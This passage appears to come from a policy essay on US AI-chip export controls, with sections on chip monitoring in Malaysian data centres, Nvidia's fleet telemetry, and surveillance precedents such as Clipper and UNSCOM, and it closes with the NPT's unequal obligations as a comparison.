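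If China did apply the decree, Malaysian companies would suffer first, because data centres in Johor would face two conflicting foreign laws. A data centre that turned Alibaba away because of the American rule could be sued in a Chinese court, and one that accepted Alibaba without a licence could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. Europe's experience suggests that most companies would obey whichever government could hurt them more. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it depended on American finance.

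### China's rare-earth controls

On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, that copied the American method. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would also have needed one for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, a requirement very close to the foreign direct product rule.

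Under these controls, a German company could have needed the Chinese government's permission to sell a German-made magnet to a French customer. The 0.1% threshold was far below the usual US threshold of 25%. China also said it would review case by case any application involving the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, so the US government evidently objected to such rules when another country imposed them.

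The part of the controls that applies abroad was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 the Commerce Ministry extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China kept its April 2025 requirement for licences to export seven rare earths, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Those licences cover exports from China itself, so their legal basis is much firmer.

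Retaliation explains only part of China's rare-earth controls. Washington had tightened its own rules on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies ten days earlier, but China's controls covered companies everywhere, including in countries that had done nothing to China. China's inconsistency doesn't make the American rule lawful, but it makes it harder for China to argue that states generally regard such rules as unlawful, because a state's own conduct is evidence of what it accepts as lawful. A Malaysian objection to both countries' rules would be more convincing.

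### Whether buyers can go elsewhere

American officials can reply that a company that chooses to buy an American chip accepts the conditions that come with it, as it would accept the terms of a software licence, and that a company that dislikes the conditions can buy from someone else. The first point is fairly good for new sales, because the Malaysian company knows before it orders that it will need a licence to rent a large number of chips to Chinese customers, and it has no legal right to Nvidia's products.

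The reply is much weaker for chips sold before November 2026, because their owners could not have agreed to a condition that did not yet exist. Many sales contracts require buyers to follow American export law, including later changes to it. But relying on these contracts comes close to the contract argument that the European Community rejected in 1982, and people who bought the chips second-hand may not have signed one.

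Foreign buyers have few real alternatives to American chips. Nvidia dominates the market for data-centre GPUs, and its best-known rival, AMD, is also American. If a dozen countries sold comparable chips, a Malaysian company could compare Washington's conditions with other suppliers' terms. Because nearly all the suppliers answer to the US government, its conditions work more like a law that the company had no part in making.

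Huawei is the obvious alternative to American suppliers, but in May 2025 BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's chips. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local project would use Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew her remarks within days. Her reasons are unclear, so this doesn't prove that Washington forced her to. But the United States can hardly tell buyers to go elsewhere while warning them that using the main non-American option may be illegal. If BIS wants to argue that buyers have a choice, it should stop claiming jurisdiction over people who merely use Huawei's chips outside the United States.

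The EU has a less intrusive way of controlling resale. Since March 2024 it has required its exporters to put a clause in many contracts that forbids the buyer to re-export sensitive goods to Russia. The exporters, not the EU, enforce the clause against their customers. BIS could require Nvidia to put a similar clause in its contracts to cover large rentals to Chinese firms. The clause would be harder to apply to second-hand owners, and Nvidia would have to police its own customers, which it has little reason to do well. But the Malaysian company would owe its duty to Nvidia, under a contract it had signed, rather than to the US government.

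### Entering the building

An American official inspecting chips in Johor needs Malaysia's permission, even if the company has agreed to the inspection. A company can let a private auditor in, but it can't authorise a foreign official to exercise government powers on Malaysian soil. In many end-use checks the official has no power to force entry or seize records, and host governments often tolerate these visits. The legal problem becomes serious when the official compels someone to cooperate.

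China has insisted on formal consent. Under letters the two governments exchanged in April 2004, American officials send requests for end-use visits to China's Commerce Ministry, which arranges each visit and sends its own people along. China could accept this because American officials act only with its permission, but the arrangement also lets China delay a visit without openly refusing it. By 2022 American officials were complaining about long delays, some of them during the pandemic, and BIS responded by threatening to list companies whose governments held up checks. Over the following year BIS took dozens of Chinese companies off the Unverified List after successful checks.

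That record suggests that a country can consent under pressure. China agreed to the visits, but its companies stood to lose American supplies if the visits didn't happen. Whether this counts as free consent depends partly on how badly the companies need the supplies, which raises the problem of market power again.

Malaysia consented in a trade agreement that Prime Minister Anwar signed with Trump in October 2025. In return for better tariff treatment, Malaysia agreed to cooperate on controlling sensitive technology, align with existing unilateral US export controls, and keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures, so it shows what Malaysia was willing to sign more clearly than what binds it now. Anwar's refusal in December 2026 to turn away Chinese investors suggests that he reads the commitment narrowly.

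Host countries could mostly resolve the jurisdictional objection by adopting matching controls in their own law. If Malaysia's parliament required a permit for large rentals to Chinese companies, Malaysian officials would be applying Malaysian law to a building in Malaysia, and territory is the strongest basis for jurisdiction. China could still object that the rule was discriminatory, but not that American law was being applied in Johor. However, Malaysia would be copying controls that another government writes and can change without asking it. Malaysia could reduce this problem by agreeing to specific rules with expiry dates and reserving the right to refuse later ones.

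The alignment clause does not appear to give American officials any right to inspect data centres. The two governments would need a separate arrangement for that.

### Inspecting with the host

Joint inspections would be the most practical arrangement. Malaysian officials would enter under Malaysian law, with an American officer present, and check the chips against serial numbers from Nvidia and BIS. Joint visits would also ease BIS's shortage of officers, since a team visiting two sites a week could inspect all 117 of Malaysia's approved data-centre projects in a little over a year.

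The raid on Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary shows that a host government can find what US officials are looking for, and that it won't always protect a large investor. But this was one raid in a criminal inquiry, so it is weak evidence of how well routine inspections would work.

American officials would worry that a ministry wanting to keep investors could warn a data centre about an inspection. The team can make a warning less useful by waiting until it arrives to choose which serial numbers to check. A company that had secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips could borrow 500 from a neighbour to match the expected count, but the borrowed chips would have the wrong serial numbers. The method still depends on markings that are hard to fake, and on an agreed deadline for admitting the team. Malaysia should also get the full results, because it would be using its own legal powers and might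 need the evidence in its own courts.

Joint inspections can show where the chips are without settling whether the United States may decide who rents them. The United States could start with inspections for smuggling, which Malaysia also says it wants to stop, and negotiate over rentals separately.

In China, joint inspection would have to go through the government from the start. If Chinese officials declared the customer screening that BIS requires of H200 buyers improper under Decree 835, a buyer that continued screening could be punished in China for keeping its promise to BIS. Visits under the 2004 letters can avoid this problem because the Commerce Ministry arranges them, but the letters were written for a licensing system concerned mainly with where goods had gone.

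## The objection that monitoring gathers intelligence

If Malaysian and American officials inspected a data centre in Johor together, the visit would be lawful, but the Americans would still learn more about a foreign company's computers. Critics fear that Washington will use such knowledge for purposes beyond catching smugglers, such as choosing targets in a war or helping American companies compete. How reasonable this fear is depends on the kind of information and who can obtain it.

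### From the country to the workload

Monitoring could reveal seven kinds of information, listed here roughly from least to most sensitive:

| Information | What an outsider could learn | US measures that collect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Whether a chip has left the place its licence allows | Location signals, if the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department chooses them |
| Building | Where to send an inspector, or aim a missile | Licence applications and end-use checks |
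| Number of chips | How large a model the site could train | Licence applications; twice-yearly reports from approved data centres |
| Owner | Which company or ministry is investing in AI | Licence applications and customer checks |
| Tenant | Who uses the chips without owning them | Applications to sell H200s to China; licences under the November 2026 rule |
| Power and usage patterns | When a training run began, how long it lasted and roughly how big it was | No US rule, but Nvidia's fleet software gathers them |
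| Workload | The model, its training data and its purpose | No measure reads it, though the exception for recommender systems depends on what the customer is computing |

The order is only approximate. Most commercial data centres advertise their addresses, but a military one may be secret, and its location would then matter more than its number of chips.

A chip's location is the least sensitive information to collect, but also the least useful to investigators. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the Chip Security Act, points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. Location alone doesn't show which, so BIS also asks some companies about their tenants.

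BIS asks for more when the buyer is in China. Besides customer checks and a list of remote users, its January 2026 rule on H200s requires the exporter to describe the physical security of the buyer's site. The exporter must also verify that cloud customers will get BIS's permission before passing models trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't cover. BIS says it will confirm the answers "using any methods it deems appropriate". A description of a data centre's guards and locks helps BIS judge whether someone could steal the chips, but it would also help someone plan a break-in.

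Power and usage readings are probably the most revealing data apart from the workload itself. A training run keeps nearly all the chips busy for weeks, whereas use of a finished model rises and falls with the time of day. If the Johor company's 2,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days, they would carry out about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ that the Biden administration used as its reporting threshold. Someone with the readings could estimate the number of operations without seeing any of the training data, and someone who also had the customer list could guess whose model it was.

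### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia collects readings of this kind through a service called Fleet Intelligence. The company described the service as "opt-in" when announcing it in December 2025, and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways to access a chip).

A data centre that uses the service installs a small program on its servers. According to Nvidia's description for developers, the program reports the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation and errors to Nvidia's cloud. TechSpot explains that the operator can view the data for all its sites together, a single site or a single server. Nvidia told the hardware news site Wccftech that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

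The program can read data but can't change how a chip works, and Nvidia publishes the program's source code so that customers can check what it sends. These are good answers to the fear of sabotage but not to the fear of surveillance, because customers can't check what happens to the readings once Nvidia has them.

The service can also confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. The chip signs a record of its own configuration, and a separate Nvidia service checks the record and returns only "pass" or "fail". But this check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. From the H100s in Johor, which are older, Nvidia would collect the power readings, which are more sensitive, but not the signed proof of identity, which is the most useful part against smuggling.

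On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence service to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement came a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that Nvidia's best chips had reached China (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

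The announcement mentions only identity and location, and does not specify whether a neocloud may switch off the other readings. Nvidia called the data "customer managed and customizable" in 2025, so perhaps this is allowed. Nvidia could easily make a clear promise to allow it, which would remove much of the objection.

Nvidia made that promise harder to believe by announcing, on the same day, a new vice president for global intelligence. This executive will lead a team with government experience that will deal with the American intelligence and national security community. The team may only exchange tips about smugglers, but a Malaysian customer has just learned that the company receiving its data is also setting up an office to talk to intelligence agencies.

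Nvidia may also be learning about tenants. In *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds to name their customers and say how much computing each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, the company can combine customer lists with usage readings.

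### The H20 affair

China made the intelligence objection most forcefully in 2025, over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked sales of the chip in April, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the administration let sales resume in July.

On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors their makers had deliberately installed. It suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published an AI plan that proposed exploring location checks on advanced chips.

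On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that people had exposed "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that the company's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. It did not name the experts, describe a flaw or say that anyone had tested an H20.

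Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). This denial covered access and control but not location. By December Nvidia had confirmed that it had developed location software and demonstrated it in private, so the regulator was right that the company could track its chips. But customers have to install that software, so its existence isn't evidence of a hidden tracker in the H20.

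In August 2025 Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop making parts for it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

Fear of backdoors can't explain the whole collapse. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had boasted in July that America was selling China only its fourth-best chip, and Geopolitechs describes a sharp rise in Chinese scepticism after such remarks. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly approved some purchases of the H200, a more powerful chip from the same company and generation as the H20. They would probably not have done so if they had found a backdoor in the H20.

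Chinese authorities have apparently never published technical evidence of a backdoor. This silence counts heavily against the accusation, since a demonstration would have embarrassed Washington and helped Chinese chipmakers. It doesn't fully clear Nvidia, because nobody outside the company can easily check 80 billion transistors and the secret software that runs them. Nvidia could reduce the doubt by letting independent experts examine that software.

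There is better evidence of American trackers in shipments than in the chips themselves. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, cites an August 2025 Reuters report about tracking devices in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. According to Reuters, American authorities had hidden the devices in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert. This is an old police method and much narrower than putting a tracker in every chip. But documents published in 2014 showed that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, had also intercepted networking equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it. A foreign buyer who found an unfamiliar device in a server could not tell whether it was there to catch smugglers or to spy.

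### The Clipper chip

CGTN and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both compare the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed to encrypt phone calls and the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to keep a copy, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a call. The public objected fiercely, only one commercial phone ever used the chip, and the government abandoned it.

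In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Each call carried a coded record that identified the key the police would need to request, and the receiving phone checked that the record was valid. The check allowed only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep guessing until a false record passed. Users could then keep the encryption but stop the police from decrypting their calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes this as unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is nearly the opposite of what Blaze found.

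The flaw matters for chip tracking because a smuggler also wants to pass a check dishonestly. If someone could copy a chip's secret key, a computer in Johor could respond to checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The government would then have imposed tracking on every honest owner and still missed the smuggler.

The comparison is weak in other respects. Clipper existed to let the government listen to private conversations, whereas a signal-delay check measures distance and never touches the workload. Clipper also needed special hardware and a secret algorithm. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that a software update would be enough for such checks and that they would locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

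The two sides also disagree about kill switches, and both exaggerate. CGTN says the bill provides for one. The Senate's 2025 version only told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, and the Commerce Department to study checks on workloads. The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them, so Nvidia could still choose to add one and Congress could require one later.

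The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a better argument, which is that monitoring could weaken security at home. American and allied governments use the same chips, so a hacker who found a flaw in the tracking software might be able to locate sensitive American computers as well as Chinese ones. The US government therefore has its own reasons to collect as little data as possible.

Crypto AG is a closer precedent for a secret backdoor. The Swiss company sold code machines to more than 100 governments, including India's. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that the agencies could read the messages. Journalists published the full story in 2020. The case is a reason a government might not accept a supplier's denial as proof, though it isn't evidence that Nvidia is doing the same.

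### Data in company hands

Supporters of the bill reply that the government wouldn't hold the location data. The Action Fund says companies would receive it and would notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that Nvidia's customers already let the company monitor their power use, which is more revealing than a chip's rough location. That is a fair point about how little location adds, but it also means that an American company may already hold the more sensitive data.

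American agencies have several ways to get data from American companies, and BIS has the most direct one. The Export Control Reform Act lets it subpoena records for its investigations. Confidentiality rules prevent BIS from publishing those records but generally let it share them with other agencies. Nvidia's new requirement goes further than the arrangement the Action Fund describes, since neoclouds will have to produce location records for BIS audits even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

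Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the power most relevant to spying, allows the government to compel American communications and cloud companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress passed it in 2008 and must renew it periodically. A special court reviews the general procedures each year but doesn't approve individual targets, of whom there were about 268,000 in 2023. In 2024 Congress extended the law to many businesses that merely have access to communications equipment, apparently to cover data centres.

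There is no public evidence that an agency has used section 702 to obtain chip data, and the law may not cover it. The target must be a foreign person or organisation, and the information must concern subjects such as defence, foreign affairs or weapons. The law would probably cover a Chinese military laboratory that rented chips in Johor, but not a Malaysian bank training a fraud detector. It is also unclear whether a stream of temperature and power readings counts as a communication. But section 702 orders are secret, so a data centre in Johor couldn't find out whether Nvidia had received one.

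CGTN cites the NSA's PRISM programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, as a case of spying through "software backdoors", but PRISM relied on section 702 orders to companies. This weakens the supporters' reply, because an agency that can order a company to hand over data doesn't need a backdoor in the chip.

The CLOUD Act of 2018, by contrast, applies mainly to criminal investigations. It makes providers under American jurisdiction produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. Nvidia therefore couldn't keep its readings from American investigators by storing them on a server in Kuala Lumpur. Investigators still need a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the data. Since smuggling chips is a crime, the law fits the declared purpose of monitoring better than it fits espionage.

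American officials rejected the argument that customers' data is safe because a company holds it when Huawei made that argument. Huawei insisted for years that it would never give the Chinese government its foreign customers' data, and the officials answered that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work. American companies differ in that they can fight an order in court, and sometimes do. Their foreign customers have much less protection, because section 702 exists to collect information about foreigners.

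So keeping the data with Nvidia stops officials from routinely browsing it, but an agency that wants the records of a particular data centre can still demand them, unless Nvidia never had them.

### The inspectors in Iraq

The United States has used arms inspections as cover for spying before. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts, and the United States also supplied a spy plane.

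Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment before UNSCOM's inspectors arrived, so from 1996 the inspectors carried radio scanners into Iraq and recorded the units' conversations. American, British and Israeli specialists helped to interpret the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, which was meant to find hidden weapons. In 1998 American agencies took over the eavesdropping and reportedly decided how much of the results UNSCOM would see.

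American agencies also ran an operation that UNSCOM's leaders said they had known nothing about. UNSCOM used a radio network to send pictures to Baghdad from its cameras at Iraqi industrial sites. American technicians who worked on the network hid equipment in it that intercepted Iraqi military communications. Much of what the equipment collected was unrelated to banned weapons.

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy, and in March the Post described the equipment hidden in the camera network. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. The strikes hit some of the security units that the eavesdroppers had listened to, which made it harder to dismiss Iraq's complaint that inspectors had helped to choose targets.

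The revelations therefore didn't end the inspections, but they ruined UNSCOM's chances of resuming them. In December 1999 the Security Council voted 11 to none to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

The Council had the UN employ and pay UNMOVIC's inspectors so that they would owe their jobs to the UN instead of their own governments. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, also insisted that governments could tell the inspectors where to look but would get no intelligence in return. This made spying harder, but it also gave intelligence agencies less reason to help the inspectors, who need that help when a government hides things.

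UNSCOM's camera network in Iraq is the closest parallel to chip monitoring. In both, one country supplies equipment that another can't easily examine, and a legitimate purpose could conceal another one. The UNSCOM case also shows that an international body can't protect the country it inspects if it doesn't know what its own equipment does. The parallel is weaker for Malaysia, which Washington wants as a trading partner, because Washington wanted to overthrow Iraq's government. It applies better to China, which the United States could end up fighting in a war.

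### Telling the inspector less

UNMOVIC's rules depended on people obeying them. Engineers can protect sensitive information more strongly by designing the checks so that the inspector never receives it.

The simplest design for checking location gives a yes-or-no answer. A server times the chip's response, works out whether the chip could be in China, reports the result and deletes the timing. BIS would learn that a chip in Malaysia had passed, but not where in the country it was. Nvidia's integrity check similarly returns only a pass or a fail.

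The inspector must not be free to choose new questions, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a chip's location. Each well-chosen question halves the area where the chip could be. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about a hundredth of Malaysia, so seven questions could narrow a chip's position to an area that size. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance on one fixed question, such as whether the chip could be in China.

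A third party could run the servers so that neither Nvidia nor BIS sees the timings. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s using servers rented from Google. Ordinary cloud servers can therefore do the job, but Google is an American company subject to the same laws as Nvidia. A Singaporean company or a Malaysian university would be harder for American agencies to compel. By one estimate that Transformer cites, a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and Southeast Asian governments could easily afford their share.

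BIS would worry that a Malaysian operator might lie to protect a local company. Malaysia and the United States could each run a server and accept a pass only if both servers agreed. Each government would then see its own timings, but neither could fake a pass alone. For chips, this arrangement seems to exist only as an idea.

Checking the workload without revealing it is much harder. Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads, where an inspector needs to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Their solution, called an information barrier, is a sealed box containing a detector that measures the warhead's radiation. The inspector sees only a green or red light. Britain and Norway built a prototype and tested it in a joint exercise in 2009, using radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. Both sides have to trust the box, since the warhead's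 owner fears that it leaks secrets and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged the light.

An equivalent for AI might confirm that a data centre had not trained a model above an agreed size. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code that cannot be used to reconstruct the model. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the developer's record of the training run. Shavit and colleagues have used small language models to test ways of checking such records, but apparently nobody has tried the whole system in a large data centre.

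Recent Nvidia chips already offer some protection for workloads through "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's data so that even the data centre's owner can't read it. An inspector who walked through the building would learn nothing about the model. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could steal keys from the Intel and AMD processors that such systems rely on.

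The quickest improvement would be a reduced version of Fleet Intelligence for the neoclouds that have to use it. It would confirm each chip's identity, report the one agreed fact about its location, and send no power or usage readings. Nvidia already has most of the parts for its newer chips, but for the H100s it would have to add the signed proof of identity that the service lacks. BIS could still check for smuggled chips, and Nvidia would have much less data to hand over if an intelligence agency asked.

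## The nuclear treaty's discrimination problem and how far it carries over

Malaysia has let IAEA inspectors into its nuclear research reactor for decades. It accepted them when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and they have a legal right of entry that American export officers lack in Johor. The treaty is openly unequal, yet nearly every state belongs to it, so it is a good guide to how much inequality governments will accept over a dangerous technology and what they want in return.

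### Five states and the rest

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb a little over two years before the cut-off. India first tested a device in 1974, after the cut-off, so it can join only by giving up its weapons, however well it behaves.

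Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires only those other members to accept IAEA safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every member from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the resulting material is under safeguards.

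In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and members commit to allowing the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

A breach of the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons is much easier to identify than a breach of its promise to disarm. A non-nuclear state that builds a bomb plainly violates Article II. Article VI, which contains the disarmament promise, sets no deadline or warhead limit and names no inspector, so a nuclear state can claim to honour it for as long as it is willing to negotiate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding. The treaty is also hard to amend, because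 any change needs a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's board at the time.

### India's case in 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. India's representative, V.C. Trivedi, criticized it a month later in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that new countries build nuclear weapons because others already have them, so a treaty that lets the existing arsenals grow can't stop the spread for long. The draft had no article on disarmament, only hopes in the preamble. Trivedi said there was no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

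He did not object to inspection as such. The draft's article on inspections was still blank, and he wanted it to be "universal, objective and non-discriminatory". India would accept stricter controls than it had proposed if they applied to everyone. If the drafters limited the article to "non-nuclear-weapon States", he suggested deleting those words. The strictness of the inspections would then depend on what the nuclear powers would accept for themselves.

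Trivedi also noticed that Article I would let one nuclear-weapon state help another make weapons. He suggested that this might be a drafting error, but the final text still allows it. At an earlier meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, he had denied that India wanted something in return, saying, "Nobody wants any compensation." He wanted the same prohibition for all states, but the final treaty offers benefits to states that accept a different prohibition from the one that binds nuclear-weapon states.

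Romania's representative made much the same criticism that day, warning that the treaty could "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States", but Romania still joined. The critics had won a concession by then. Sweden and Mexico had proposed ways to fill the gaps on inspection and disarmament, and the final treaty included Article VI.

Indian officials were less sure of their arguments in private. Husain (1968), an Indian ambassador, listed four public objections in *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note for the government: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses, and imposed inspections only on countries without nuclear weapons. He advised the government to keep using the objection about growing arsenals but admitted that this was "purely tactical", since most countries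 thought the issue belonged in a different treaty. He also wanted India to mention inspections of the nuclear powers only lightly, because pressing the point would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union.

According to *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, a committee of senior officials then decided that India should vote for any proposal to strengthen the disarmament provisions, but say afterwards that it didn't go far enough. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India should judge the treaty by its "own interests". India abstained in the UN vote that June.

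The treaty is just as unequal whatever Indian officials wanted from it, so these notes don't refute Trivedi. But they suggest that no likely concession would have persuaded India to join. Governments that call the chip rules discriminatory may have mixed motives too. A fair test, based on Trivedi's own offer, would be to ask whether they would accept strict checks on data centres in Johor if the same checks applied in Virginia.

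### "Nuclear apartheid"

IDSA traces the phrase "atomic apartheid" to these negotiations, in which India used it to criticize a US proposal on civilian nuclear explosions rather than weapons. Engineers at the time hoped to use these explosions for work such as digging canals. Under the proposal, nuclear powers would sell this service to everyone else, and India also called the plan a commercial "super-monopoly". Article V of the treaty promised such explosions at low cost, but Husain privately conceded that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosive from a military one.

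The best-known version of the discrimination charge came after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why India's weapons should be dangerous if those of the five recognised nuclear powers made the world safer. He also noted that NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, among others, relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. In his account, only Africa and southern Asia were left without nuclear protection, and he called these "differentiated standards of national security" a kind of nuclear apartheid.

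Singh was right that many supporters of the treaty also relied on nuclear weapons. But his argument would justify a bomb for any country with a dangerous neighbour, and Pakistan tested its own about two weeks after India did. He also accused China of a "flagrant violation of the NPT" for helping Pakistan, which is inconsistent with his view that the treaty's restrictions were illegitimate. A writer in the magazine Himal Southasian rejected Singh's defence of the tests altogether, arguing that India had become safer in the decade before them and that principle played no part in them.

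Singh's remedy was either disarmament for all or a place for India among the nuclear powers. The chip dispute is similarly ambiguous about whether the goal is equal treatment or a higher rank. India wants a better rank in the American system, but granting it one would not change the position of a country like Malaysia.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty about every five years, and developing countries use the reviews to demand what Articles IV and VI promised. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, speaks for many of them. In its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), given on the first day of the 2026 conference, the group insisted that disarmament under Article VI was "neither optional nor conditional". It also denied that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 allowed the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons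 indefinitely.

A week later, the Non-Aligned Movement called on the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full safeguards themselves, close to what Trivedi had asked for in 1967, in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). In a separate statement that day on peaceful uses, it complained of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" that keep nuclear technology from developing countries. It also objected that some nuclear powers supply states outside the treaty. It named none of those states, but the complaint fits the exception that nuclear suppliers made for India in 2008. India's old grievance has partly reversed, since countries that gave up the bomb now see a country that refused to do so getting nuclear trade as well.

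The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states, though divided on much else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included criticism of modernising and expanding arsenals, and the principle that an indefinite treaty doesn't mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

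Observers disagree about why the conference failed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over one regional issue, Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Goodman is probably right about the last day, because the American delegation said it would have accepted the final draft. By then, however, the draft committed the five to very little. If Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel, members would have adopted a document that left the complaint about Article VI unanswered.

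That complaint is stronger now than it was a few years ago. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving the two without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligations. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

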